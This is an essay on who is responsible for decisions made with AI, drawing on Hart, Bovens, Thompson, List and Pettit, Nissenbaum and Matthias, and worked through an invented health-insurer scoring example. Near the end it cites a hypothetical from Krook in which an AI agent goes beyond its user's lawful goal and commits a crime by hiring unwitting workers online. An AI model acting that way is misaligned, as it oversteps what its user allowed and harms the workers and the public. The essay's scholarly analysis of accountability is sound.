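# Who answers for decisions made with AI: how responsibility is hidden, and how ethics and law can assign it

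## What it means to be responsible for a decision made with AI

Organisations now use AI systems in many decisions about people. Software ranks job applicants for a recruiter, estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or recommends a treatment to a doctor, and somebody then acts on the result. When the decision turns out to be wrong, the person harmed may ask who is responsible. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of public administration have all studied this question. It is hard to answer partly because several firms and people contribute to a single decision. The supplier of the software, the organisation that bought it, the manager who chose how to use it and the employee who signed the decision letter can each blame one of the others.

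It is hard to say who is responsible for a decision made with AI, partly because the word "responsible" has several meanings. Someone who calls a manager responsible may mean that the matter was her job, that she brought the outcome about, that a court can make her pay for it, or that she deserves blame. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

### The drunken sea captain

The usual way of dividing up these meanings comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who published it in 1967 and reprinted it in his 1968 book *Punishment and Responsibility*. He illustrated it with a story, which Karin Boxer quotes in full in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship with all aboard. He was rumoured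 to be insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. The captain maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the lost lives and property. He survived, and Hart calls him morally responsible for many deaths.

The captain's duty to keep his passengers safe is a role-responsibility, and he had it before anything went wrong. For Hart, anyone who holds a distinctive place in an organisation has a responsibility to fulfil the duties attached to it. He understood "place" loosely. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role-responsibility. An organisation can also assign a role that nobody could perform, so Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for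 AI*, propose criteria for assigning roles properly. The duty should be clear and suit its context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. A car maker that expects a driver to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle has assigned a duty the driver cannot carry out.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about, and a storm can have it as well as a person. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be *a* cause, and they borrow a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Suppose a ship sinks in a storm while its captain is drunk. It would have survived the storm if it had been handled well, and it would have survived the captain's drinking in calm weather. The storm and the drinking were enough to sink it only in combination,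 so both were causes, and the captain is still causally responsible even if he is right that the storm was a cause.

Legal liability means that a court can punish an actor or order it to pay compensation. Criminal liability generally requires a prohibited act and a state of mind such as intention or recklessness. In negligence, the most common civil claim of this kind in English-speaking legal systems, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

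Porter and colleagues split moral responsibility into two steps. An actor is the author of an outcome if it came from a voluntary exercise of their agency, and other people may then reasonably ask for their reasons. The actor is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally owe one another, so a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame.

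This list differs a little from Hart's, which put legal and moral liability under one heading and counted the mental capacity that the doctors certified as a separate sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues leave capacity out because they take it for granted in the people they discuss, though not in machines. In their view an AI system can cause an outcome and have tasks, but it cannot bear moral or legal duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system recognises it as a person. Companies are legal persons, and Porter and colleagues trace a company's moral responsibility back to its individual members.

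Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but never as sufficient. They mention that NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advises people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. The claim that causation is necessary needs a qualification, because the law they describe includes vicarious liability. Under it, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed, even if the employer did nothing to bring it about.

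### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds both conditions at the centre of Hart's book and traces them back at least to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example in which John presses a button on a wall, starting a treadmill that Mary is standing on. Mary falls and breaks an arm. John would have lacked control if someone had shoved him against the button. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he lacked knowledge, and at first sight he is not to blame.

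Philosophers have proposed four things John would have to be aware of: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences may be and, more controversially, that he could do something else. For the consequences, most of these philosophers require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

Most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. John, for example, may have thrown away the operating booklet that the fitness centre gave him when it hired him, or walked past a sign above the button that read "Caution: activates treadmill". Philosophers disagree about when a person is to blame for being ignorant. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the blame must go back to an earlier moment when the person consciously knew that he was doing wrong. Critics object that this view would often excuse a babysitter who forgets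 an infant's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food, and that people could avoid blame by taking care not to think about what they do.

That dispute matters for decisions made with AI because the people who use such systems often know little about them. On Zimmerman's view, many of them have an excuse. On the critics' view, one has to ask what they could and should have found out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that judges in several American states have used risk scores in sentencing and parole without fully understanding how the software calculated the probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. It also describes an operator of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, who failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. It showed so many cryptic error messages,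 most of them irrelevant to patient safety, that she had got used to ignoring them. In a sense the warning was in front of her, but whether she ought to have understood it depends largely on choices that other people had made about the machine.

### Answering for a decision

A person can be morally responsible for a decision without being accountable for it, that is, without having to explain it to anyone. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gave the definition of accountability that many later writers use in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor, who can be an official or a whole organisation, and a forum, which can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers,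 and the actor may face consequences.

Each part of the definition excludes something that people often call accountability. A company that publishes information about its software is transparent, but Bovens does not count this as accountability unless a particular body examines the information and can question the company. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because an actor gives an account after the fact. Scholars disagree over whether the forum must be able to impose consequences, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor merely volunteers information, but he avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without being able to punish anyone. In another article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguishes this arrangement from accountability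 as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an official accountable. The virtue is hard to measure, whereas it is fairly easy to check whether an actor has to face a forum.

Answering for a decision is therefore different from causing it. A storm can help sink a ship, but it has no reasons to give. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a captain, who answers for everything that happens on board, including what the crew did, and a parent, who answers for a child. Drawing on J. R. Lucas, the legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008) that Hart thought too much about blame, whereas in ordinary life people look for the responsible person largely to learn why something happened. For Gardner, responsibility at its most basic is the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself, by justifying what one did or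 offering an excuse.

In Porter and colleagues' view, an AI system is more like a storm that sinks a ship than a captain who must answer for the loss. A chatbot can produce what reads like a reason for refusing a loan, but it has no duty to give one and faces no consequences. Only a person or an organisation can give the applicant an account in Bovens's sense.

### The chain behind the decision

Usually, several parties could be responsible for a decision made with AI. One is the developer that trains the underlying model. Two others are the provider and the deployer, both defined in Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal,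 non-professional purposes. A provider can therefore sell, under its own brand, a product that runs on another firm's model. A bank that builds an AI tool for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

Inside the deployer, a manager decides what the system is for and how staff should use it. An approver, the employee who must confirm the system's recommendation before it takes effect, handles each case. The person affected is at the end of the chain. Real chains can be longer. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a study of AI in hiring, also includes data vendors and platform providers.

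Different parties in the chain tend to hold control and knowledge. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers often don't share what they know about their systems' risks, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and a supplier may not even realise that it has created a risk. The developer can change the model but never sees the applicant, while the approver has the applicant's file but little idea how the model produced the score.

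Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a human resources employee who uses software to rate CVs. She is poorly trained, her managers strongly encourage her to use the tool, and she has no time to assess candidates independently. Asked for her reasons, she can truthfully reply that the score seemed the fairest and most accurate basis available to her. Loi and Spielkamp think that no reasonable person should accept this as an adequate account, because she does not know that the software is unsuited to the post. They do not clear her of responsibility, since relying on the tool was still her own act. But the rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation only from her department, and not from the boss who set her training and hours or the firm that wrote the software, although they could tell him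 more.

### Nobody to ask

Someone who asks for an account of a decision and gets none cannot tell why from the lack of an answer alone. Perhaps nobody is responsible, because everyone involved took reasonable care and the harm came from system behaviour that none of them could have foreseen or controlled. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that increasingly complex computer systems make such cases more common, and philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. Where a gap exists, even a complete record of events will not identify a responsible person, because nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

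Over two years, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. This is an example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who is responsible when a great many people contribute to an outcome. According to the encyclopedia entry on computing, it doesn't follow that no one was responsible, since many of those involved could have acted differently. Good records or a patient inquiry can supply at least some of the missing knowledge of who did what.

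A third possibility is that somebody has arranged or described the decision so that outsiders cannot tell whom to ask. Porter and colleagues hold that a moral duty cannot be transferred to an AI system, but observe that firms and individuals may talk as if they had done so, or otherwise hide behind the system's complexity and apparent independence. Philosophers use the term agency laundering for one form of this, in which an organisation gives a technology part of a decision and lets the technology's role deflect demands to account for the decision. This kind of concealment is possible only if there is somebody responsible to conceal. Outsiders seldom have the evidence of intent needed to prove it deliberate, and an arrangement that is merely convenient for the organisation can make it just as hard for them to tell who is responsible.

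These situations are easy to confuse, and some people stand to benefit from the confusion. A firm can claim a responsibility gap to hide who made the decision. It can also keep its executives ignorant, so that none of them seems to meet the knowledge condition. As with John's unread booklet, a director who chose not to learn how a system performs may have to answer for that choice, whatever he knew on the day of the harm. A firm that says nobody could have known should be able to show what it did to find out.

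### An invented example

In this invented case, a health insurer buys a scoring tool from a supplier, and the insurer's claims director sets the cut-off. The tool marks 400 claims a day for refusal. One doctor, working eight hours a day, must approve each refusal, and reading a claim properly takes 12 minutes. The insurer wrongly refuses a patient's claim. Who must answer for the refusal?

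## How responsibility is assigned in large organisations

Long before anyone used scoring software, it was hard to find out who had made a decision in a large organisation. A government policy may start in a committee and pass through several offices, and by the time it takes effect some of the people who proposed it have left for other jobs. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and he thought it hard even in principle to say which official is morally responsible.

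### Thompson's case for personal responsibility

People usually deal with the difficulty by blaming either the person at the top or everyone, and Thompson rejects both. He traces the idea of blaming the top to the sociologist Max Weber. Authority in real governments seldom runs in a clean line from the leader down, and a leader only partly controls her subordinates, so it is often unfair to blame her for what they did. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and that the announcement often cuts short the search for others who were responsible.

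Blaming everyone in an organisation makes all its members equally guilty, while blaming only the organisation as a whole excuses them all. Either way, an official who protested against a policy is judged the same as the one who drafted it.

Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility. An official is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions were a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He thinks officials meet these conditions of control and knowledge more often than people suppose. They can also meet them to different degrees. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, adds that one can call an official more responsible than a colleague without working out what share of any compensation each would owe.

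Much of Thompson's argument tests the excuses that officials give. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an organisation, where employees are easily replaced. But the excuse relies on another person who would then have been responsible, and that person could say the same about the next, so if it excuses one of them, it excuses them all. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. In the 1980 article he has more sympathy for an official who stays because a successor would do worse, such as Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who kept his post for that reason. When advisers plead that somebody else made the final decision, Thompson thinks the strength of the plea depends on how much influence they had.

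Like most philosophers, Thompson holds that ignorance does not excuse officials who chose to remain ignorant or were negligent. If an oil firm gives its drilling crews strong incentives to finish quickly, an executive should know that somebody is likely to neglect safety, even if she can't foresee which crew will skip which procedure. When officials say that they had no choice, they usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. Aristotle's sea captain must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship, but we can still ask whether he chose well. Similarly, American regulators may have had to allow risky deepwater drilling, but they had the authority to make the oil companies spend more on safety.

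Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. No individual caused all of the environmental damage, but an investigator who asks who failed to take the usual precautions at the well is more likely to identify individuals.

Thompson's main example of an inquiry that did not look for names is the commission the US Congress set up after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission interviewed hundreds of people, but in its 567-page report, published in 2004, it declined to judge any of the individuals who had made the key decisions. One of the co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson finds the political calculation understandable but thinks it spoiled the recommendations.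 The report found, for example, that "information was not shared", but a reader who wanted to redesign the agencies could not learn from this who had failed to share it, or why. He thinks an inquiry has to find out who did what even if nobody will be punished.

Thompson admits that personal responsibility has a limit. Even after every individual has been given the blame he or she deserves, the harm may be far larger than all of their faults added together. He therefore turns to the people who design organisations, or who could have changed a bad design and did not. Looking for past designers raises the problem of many hands again, since an organisation's structure is usually the work of many people over a long time. So he proposes appointing named overseers after a disaster to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If it fails again, everyone will know whom to blame. The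 overseers need to be independent and also to know the organisation well, which is a difficult combination because the people who know most tend to be insiders with friends there. Thompson notes the irony that his remedy adds more hands. It also addresses only future failures, so it offers little to somebody whom the organisation has already harmed.

### Bovens's four models

When a forum (the body that demands an account, such as a parliament or a court) faces a large organisation, it has to decide whom to call. Bovens (2005) distinguishes four answers in *Public Accountability*.

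In corporate accountability, the organisation itself must answer to the forum, such as a court. Courts often prefer this because they don't have to work out which official did what, and most Western legal systems allow it in some form (see the section on company law). The model depends on organisations learning from penalties as a person might, and Bovens doubts that they always do. Organisations often put their other objectives ahead of outside norms. A penalty may come too late, or fall on innocent members along with guilty ones. If the organisation is a public body, the taxpayer pays the fine, and an organisation that can credibly threaten to go into liquidation may escape the penalty altogether.

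Hierarchical accountability means that the person at the top answers for everyone below, and each manager answers to the one above. This is the official arrangement in most public organisations. It lets an outsider know at once whom to ask. But vital information must pass through many levels to reach the top and arrives late or incomplete, so ministers often know little about what their departments do. Bovens reports that parliaments in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have tended to hold ministers responsible only for matters that they personally knew about and could influence. That is fairer to the minister, but it leaves nobody answering to parliament for much of what a department does. The model can also produce scapegoats. Derek Lewis, who ran the British prison service, had met almost all the performance targets in his contract when the government dismissed him after IRA prisoners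 escaped.

Under collective accountability, the forum may pick any member and hold that person accountable for the whole. This quickly solves the practical problem of whom to hold accountable, but it treats very different people alike. Bovens gives the example of fraud at Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, where it matters a great deal whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them, or a statistician who was just processing data. He thinks the model suits only small bodies whose members decide together, such as a cabinet.

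Individual accountability judges each official by what he or she personally did. In professional discipline, for example, a medical tribunal asks how far a doctor's own conduct fell short of the standards of the profession. Junior staff cannot avoid blame by pointing to their superiors, and superiors do not have to take the blame for everyone. Bovens prefers this model, but argues in *The Quest for Responsibility* that it is promising only if individuals have the chance to behave responsibly. In a strict hierarchy with strong pressure to conform, an employee who sees that something is wrong may have no realistic way of acting on it, so Bovens also wants protection for whistle-blowers.

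Thompson and Bovens thus reach similar conclusions, although Thompson says less about the pressures on a junior employee. Neither would abandon corporate penalties. Thompson objects only to the view that the organisation alone should be held responsible.

How a forum demands an account also changes how people decide. Bovens describes an experiment by Adelberg and Batson in which participants divided scholarship money among poor students but did not have enough for everyone who qualified. Participants who knew they would have to justify their decisions gave everyone about the same amount, which was too little for most to continue their studies. Those who expected no scrutiny gave adequate grants to the neediest and nothing to the rest. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed many such experiments and concluded that people think more carefully when they learn beforehand that they will answer to a well-informed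 audience that cares how they decide and whose opinions they do not know. Answering to an audience that cares only about the result tends to make decisions worse.

### Can a group be responsible?

An old philosophical objection to the corporate model is that it seems odd to blame something that cannot intend anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, Max Weber and the philosopher H. D. Lewis denied that groups can form intentions. Thompson thinks that whether an organisation is a moral agent matters little in practice, since a court can fine it either way. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think it matters a good deal, because in some cases they can find no individual who deserves enough of the blame.

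*Responsibility incorporated* (Pettit, 2007) opens with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ship, but the courts gave nobody a proportionate penalty because they could not identify an individual who was seriously enough at fault. Pettit also worries that if the law can reach only individuals, people will have an incentive to set up an organisation that does harm for their benefit and arrange its work so that none of them is ever much to blame.

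To explain what would make a group an agent, Pettit starts *The Conversable Responsible Corporation* with a simpler case, an imaginary robot that moves around a table and stands fallen cylinders upright. It makes sense to call the robot an agent, in a thin sense, because it has a goal and some representation of its surroundings, and it uses that representation to pursue the goal. A company can meet the same description through its rules and the people who apply them. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some groups are agents over and above their members, and their most important argument concerns voting.

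Suppose the insurer in the earlier example left disputed claims to a committee of three before it bought its scoring tool. The committee had to refuse a claim if a cheaper treatment was available to the patient and would work as well as the one requested. Otherwise, it had to pay.

| | Is a cheaper treatment available? | Would it work as well? | Should we refuse the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
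| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has reasoned correctly from his or her own beliefs, and two of the three would pay the claim. Yet a majority believes that a cheaper treatment is available, a majority believes that it would work as well, and the rule requires a refusal when both are true. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma. If the committee votes directly on the claim, it pays but cannot justify the payment from its own findings. If it votes on the two questions and then applies the rule, its decision follows from its findings, but it refuses a claim that most members think it should pay.

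Replacing majority voting does not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions linked in this way, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements for every possible set of votes if it weights all members equally and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. A group that wants to make plans and justify them over several years has to be consistent, so it must give up one of these features. For example, it may let its findings on the premises settle the conclusion. Its judgement on a question can then differ from that of most of its members, which is why List and Pettit treat the group as an agent in its own right. They see nothing mysterious in this, since the group still consists only of people following rules.

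The patient then asks the committee to account for the refusal. Members 2 and 3 can truthfully say that they wanted to pay. Member 1 wanted to refuse, but may have made an honest and reasonable mistake about the treatment. If only individuals can answer for the refusal, the patient hears three fairly good excuses, and perhaps an appeal to the rule itself. The writer Dan Davies calls a rule that absorbs complaints in this way an accountability sink. But the committee as a body had the evidence and a procedure that could have produced a different result.

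According to Pettit (2009), a person is fit to be held responsible for a choice if she can recognise and respond to the reasons that bear on it, an ability that comes in degrees. He thinks a well-organised group can have this ability too. Even when the group is responsible, List and Pettit also hold individuals responsible for designing its procedures, going along with them, and carrying out its decisions.

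Members 2 and 3 arguably saw, or should have seen, where their votes were leading and could have asked the committee to reconsider. That seems right for a committee of three in one room, but it is less convincing when one department decides which treatments are available, another decides which are equivalent, and a clerk applies the rule. Large organisations commonly divide their work like this, and when they do, nobody sees the whole pattern in the table.

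### When nobody is responsible

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for a case in which several people's actions together lead to an outcome but none of them is responsible for it. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think that writers are too quick to declare such voids, so the committee may not be one, although it looks like one. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she acted as an agent, her action was one of its causes, and she had a reasonable opportunity to act in a way less likely to make her one of its causes.

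Much of the argument depends on what counts as a cause. Suppose that five directors vote unanimously for a harmful policy that needed only three votes. The policy would have passed without any one director's vote, so if a vote is a cause only when the outcome depended on it, all five directors are excused. Braham and van Hees use the test that Porter and colleagues borrowed from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Any three votes were sufficient, and each vote was necessary to some set of three, so all five directors were causes. Each of them could also have voted against the policy. A responsibility void occurs only if everyone involved fails at least one of the conditions for responsibility, which should be rare in a group whose members have real choices and know roughly what they are doing.

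The insurer's committee is a harder case. Member 2 helped to cause the refusal by voting that a cheaper treatment was available, and he could have voted the other way only by saying something he believed to be false. Whether he had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the outcome depends on whether one can reasonably ask him to do that. One solution is to divide up the outcome. Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when at least some of the responsible people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Member 2 would then answer for the finding that a cheaper treatment was available, and member 3 for the finding that it would work. They argue that a group can avoid responsibility voids only if it allows fragmentation. This may help the patient only a little, since he can get an explanation of each finding and still find nobody who answers for the refusal as a whole.

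Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes cases, such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in which some individuals are responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. This shortfall resembles the limit that Thompson found in his own approach, and it may be more common than cases in which no one is responsible.

The Dutch philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more broadly in their 2015 book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. For them, it occurs when responsibility in a group is distributed in a way that leaves a morally problematic gap. The gap can concern blame or a duty that nobody had. If each engineer on a project tests her own component well but nobody has the task of testing how the components work together, there may be no one to blame after an accident, even though a necessary task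 was never assigned. Whether a gap is a problem depends partly on what people want responsibility for. A victim who wants compensation may be content if a company pays without admitting fault, while somebody who thinks wrongdoers deserve blame will not be, and an engineer who wants to prevent the next accident will care most about the missing task. This definition is less precise than Braham and van Hees's, but it covers failures that an investigator looking only for culprits would miss.

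### What the theories assume about each member

These writers disagree about whether groups are agents and about how often nobody is responsible. But they all have in mind organisations whose members, or at least enough of them, can do the following:

- Know what they are doing and roughly what may come of it. Thompson can blame an executive for negligent ignorance only because she could have found out.
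- Refuse. A member must be able to vote no, object, resign or report the matter to somebody outside, and the cost must not be so high that it is unreasonable to expect it of her.
- Give reasons. Bovens's forum puts questions to people who can explain and justify what they did, and Pettit requires that they could have responded to better reasons at the time.
- Suffer a sanction and care about it, whether it is a fine, a dismissal or bad publicity. This holds for corporate accountability as well, since a penalty on an organisation changes what it does only if some of the people who run it would rather not pay it again.

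## Whether these theories still work when an AI system takes part

The insurer in the running example has replaced its committee of three with a scoring tool and a single doctor who approves the refusals. The tool does work that the committee members used to do, but one could treat it as another member of the organisation, and apply the theories of Thompson, Bovens, and List and Pettit as before, only if it knew what it was doing and could refuse, give reasons and suffer a sanction.

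### The scoring tool in the committee's place

A scoring tool may hold more information about a claim than the doctor has time to read. But it makes no sense to reproach the tool, as Thompson would reproach a negligent executive, for failing to notice that a hospital letter is missing from the file. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps using tools and accounts, might email the hospital to ask for the letter, but only if somebody had given it the access it needed. If nobody had, the people who set it up would deserve the reproach.

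The tool also affects what the people around it can know. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis but cannot explain the result to her patient, because neither she nor, to a large extent, the system's designers can follow how it tells positive cases from negative ones. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think that people often need less knowledge than this. If an AI system marks where two documents disagree, a person can check the result by reading the documents, without knowing how the model works. They call this functional evaluation, and they think it is always feasible in public administration as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. The insurer's doctor could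 do the same by comparing a claim with the policy. But "always" seems too strong. If the tool estimated a 70 per cent chance that a claim was fraudulent, the insurer could not check that figure by reading the one file and would have to check the tool's estimates over many claims.

The tool can mark a claim for payment, but it cannot object to the cut-off, resign or write to the regulator. Language models do decline some requests, but the developer sets those limits, as Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, and could presumably remove them. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, Schmitz and Bryson add that the organisation also loses the differences in moral outlook among its officials, which are partly why some of them question instructions or blow the whistle. One of ten claims officers might feel uneasy about refusing a certain treatment and say so, whereas a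 single tool applies the same pattern to every claim.

The tool could print "cheaper treatment available" beside each refusal, and the doctor could copy the phrase into her letter as the reason. Schmitz and Bryson compare an official who cites an AI system's output with one who cites a rule or a precedent. Both may have a good justification, but neither transfers responsibility to what they cite, and a patient who wants to challenge the reason still needs a person to argue with.

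The insurer could punish the tool only by altering or deleting it, and if it deleted a costly tool, the insurer would bear the loss. Schmitz and Bryson argue that this is not the kind of penalty that organisations depend on. People avoid misconduct partly because they do not want to lose their jobs, their standing or years of their lives, and they cannot switch off that aversion. An engineer can build an AI system that responds to rewards and penalties, but can just as easily remove the response or erase the system's memory. Giving AI systems legal personality, as some lawyers would, would not by itself change this. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, which nobody has an agreed way to measure.

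So the tool fails all four tests. The theories still work, because they already have a place for things that shape an organisation's decisions without being members of it, such as the voting rule in List and Pettit's committee. Schmitz and Bryson put AI systems in the same class as procedures and record-keeping, and they trace every line of responsibility through people. But introducing the tool also removes people from the decision. The committee had three members who could each know, refuse, explain and be sanctioned. The insurer now has one doctor, who gets little more than a minute for each claim, and the claims director, who sets the cut-off and may never see a claim.

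### Four barriers to accountability

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, warned in 1996 that people's accountability may be lost when software replaces them, and she named four barriers that make it hard to restore. She relied on Joel Feinberg's account of blame, under which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it by acting faultily. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the barriers for machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data.

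Many hands make it hard to see who caused the harm. In a machine learning project, one group may define the task and gather the data, another may choose and train the model, and a third may monitor it in use. Many projects also start from a large general-purpose model that another company trained. If the insurer's tool refuses too many patients with a rare disease, the fault may lie in the past claims it learned from, in a decision to maximise average accuracy, or in the general-purpose model. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can meet, so in their view it is usually possible to find someone responsible. They also point out that it can be unclear who is owed an account. If the tool errs more often on patients with the rare disease, the insurer may owe an account only to the patient it wrongly refused, or to every patient with the disease,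 since all of them ran a higher risk.

The second barrier, "bugs", makes it hard to see whether anyone was at fault. Programmers have long described bugs as inevitable, and Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible because even the best machine learning models make some errors. They imagine a skin cancer detection system that its developers expect to be right 94 per cent of the time. The developers can describe each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected errors. If the system does much worse in use, they can call that a bug too, even when the real cause was negligence or a difference between the training data and the actual patients.

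The excuse is narrower than it seems. Suppose that 6 per cent of the insurer's 400 daily refusals are wrong. Nobody can predict which patients will be affected, but anyone who knows the error rate can predict about 24 wrong refusals a day. A claims director who accepts that rate and gives patients no quick way to appeal has made a choice that he can be asked to explain.

Nissenbaum's third barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat. She compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues think people make this mistake more easily when developers call their systems intelligent. They object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from developers, owners and operators.

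The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep the benefits of ownership but disclaim responsibility, for example through terms that customers accept by clicking a button (see the section on contracts).

According to Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum feared that nobody would answer for a harm, sometimes because people were honestly puzzled and sometimes because they wanted to avoid blame. A barrier to accountability therefore doesn't prove that anyone is hiding responsibility.

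### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, made a stronger claim than Nissenbaum's. For some harms, he argued, there is nobody to find. The argument of Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, can be set out like this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
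2. Some machines go on learning while they are in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what they will do in a particular situation.
3. People often cannot supervise these machines, because the machine has more information than they do or works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
4. Therefore some machines cause harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

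He adds that the gap will widen because society will not give up such machines, which do work that simpler ones cannot.

In Matthias's view, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which may be unwritten. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine complicates this division of responsibility. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer may even have proved that waiting times will eventually reach their optimum, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors before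 then.

Few philosophers would dispute the first premise. The second is true of the lift, but weaker for a scoring tool whose supplier stops training it before the sale, because the insurer can then test it on thousands of past claims. Matthias grants that testing reveals something about a trained network, but he gives little weight to statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors. He points out that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, any one of them may fail. That is true, but people rarely have guarantees about anything they are responsible for. Someone who knows how often a machine fails can decide whether to use it and prepare for the failures.

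The third premise is the weakest because it treats supervision that costs too much as impossible. Reading all 400 claims properly would take ten doctors a total of 80 hours a day, but the insurer employs only one. The patient can reasonably ask who decided that and why.

Matthias does allow, in a footnote, that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the lift, but he treats this as a separate point. In many decisions made with AI, it is the main point. One of his own examples is a program for diagnosing lung cancer. Its makers tuned it to hardly ever miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could and is not to blame for a false alarm, which seems right. But the programmer can still explain the choice to a patient who had a needless scare, so someone can answer even though nobody deserves blame.

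The argument is more convincing for AI agents. Krook describes a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime by hiring people through an online labour platform, who may each think their task is innocent. The user did not intend the crime, the people hired did not know about it, and the agent cannot have criminal intent. The scenario is hypothetical, although a platform through which agents can hire people already exists. Krook proposes strict liability, which does not require proof of intent, for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers in cases of public harm. Such a law would close the legal gap by giving the courts a defendant, but it would not show that the defendant deserved blame, so the moral gap that Matthias described would remain.

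Nearly twenty years after his article, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is a different complaint from the one in his article, since everyone knows who these companies are.

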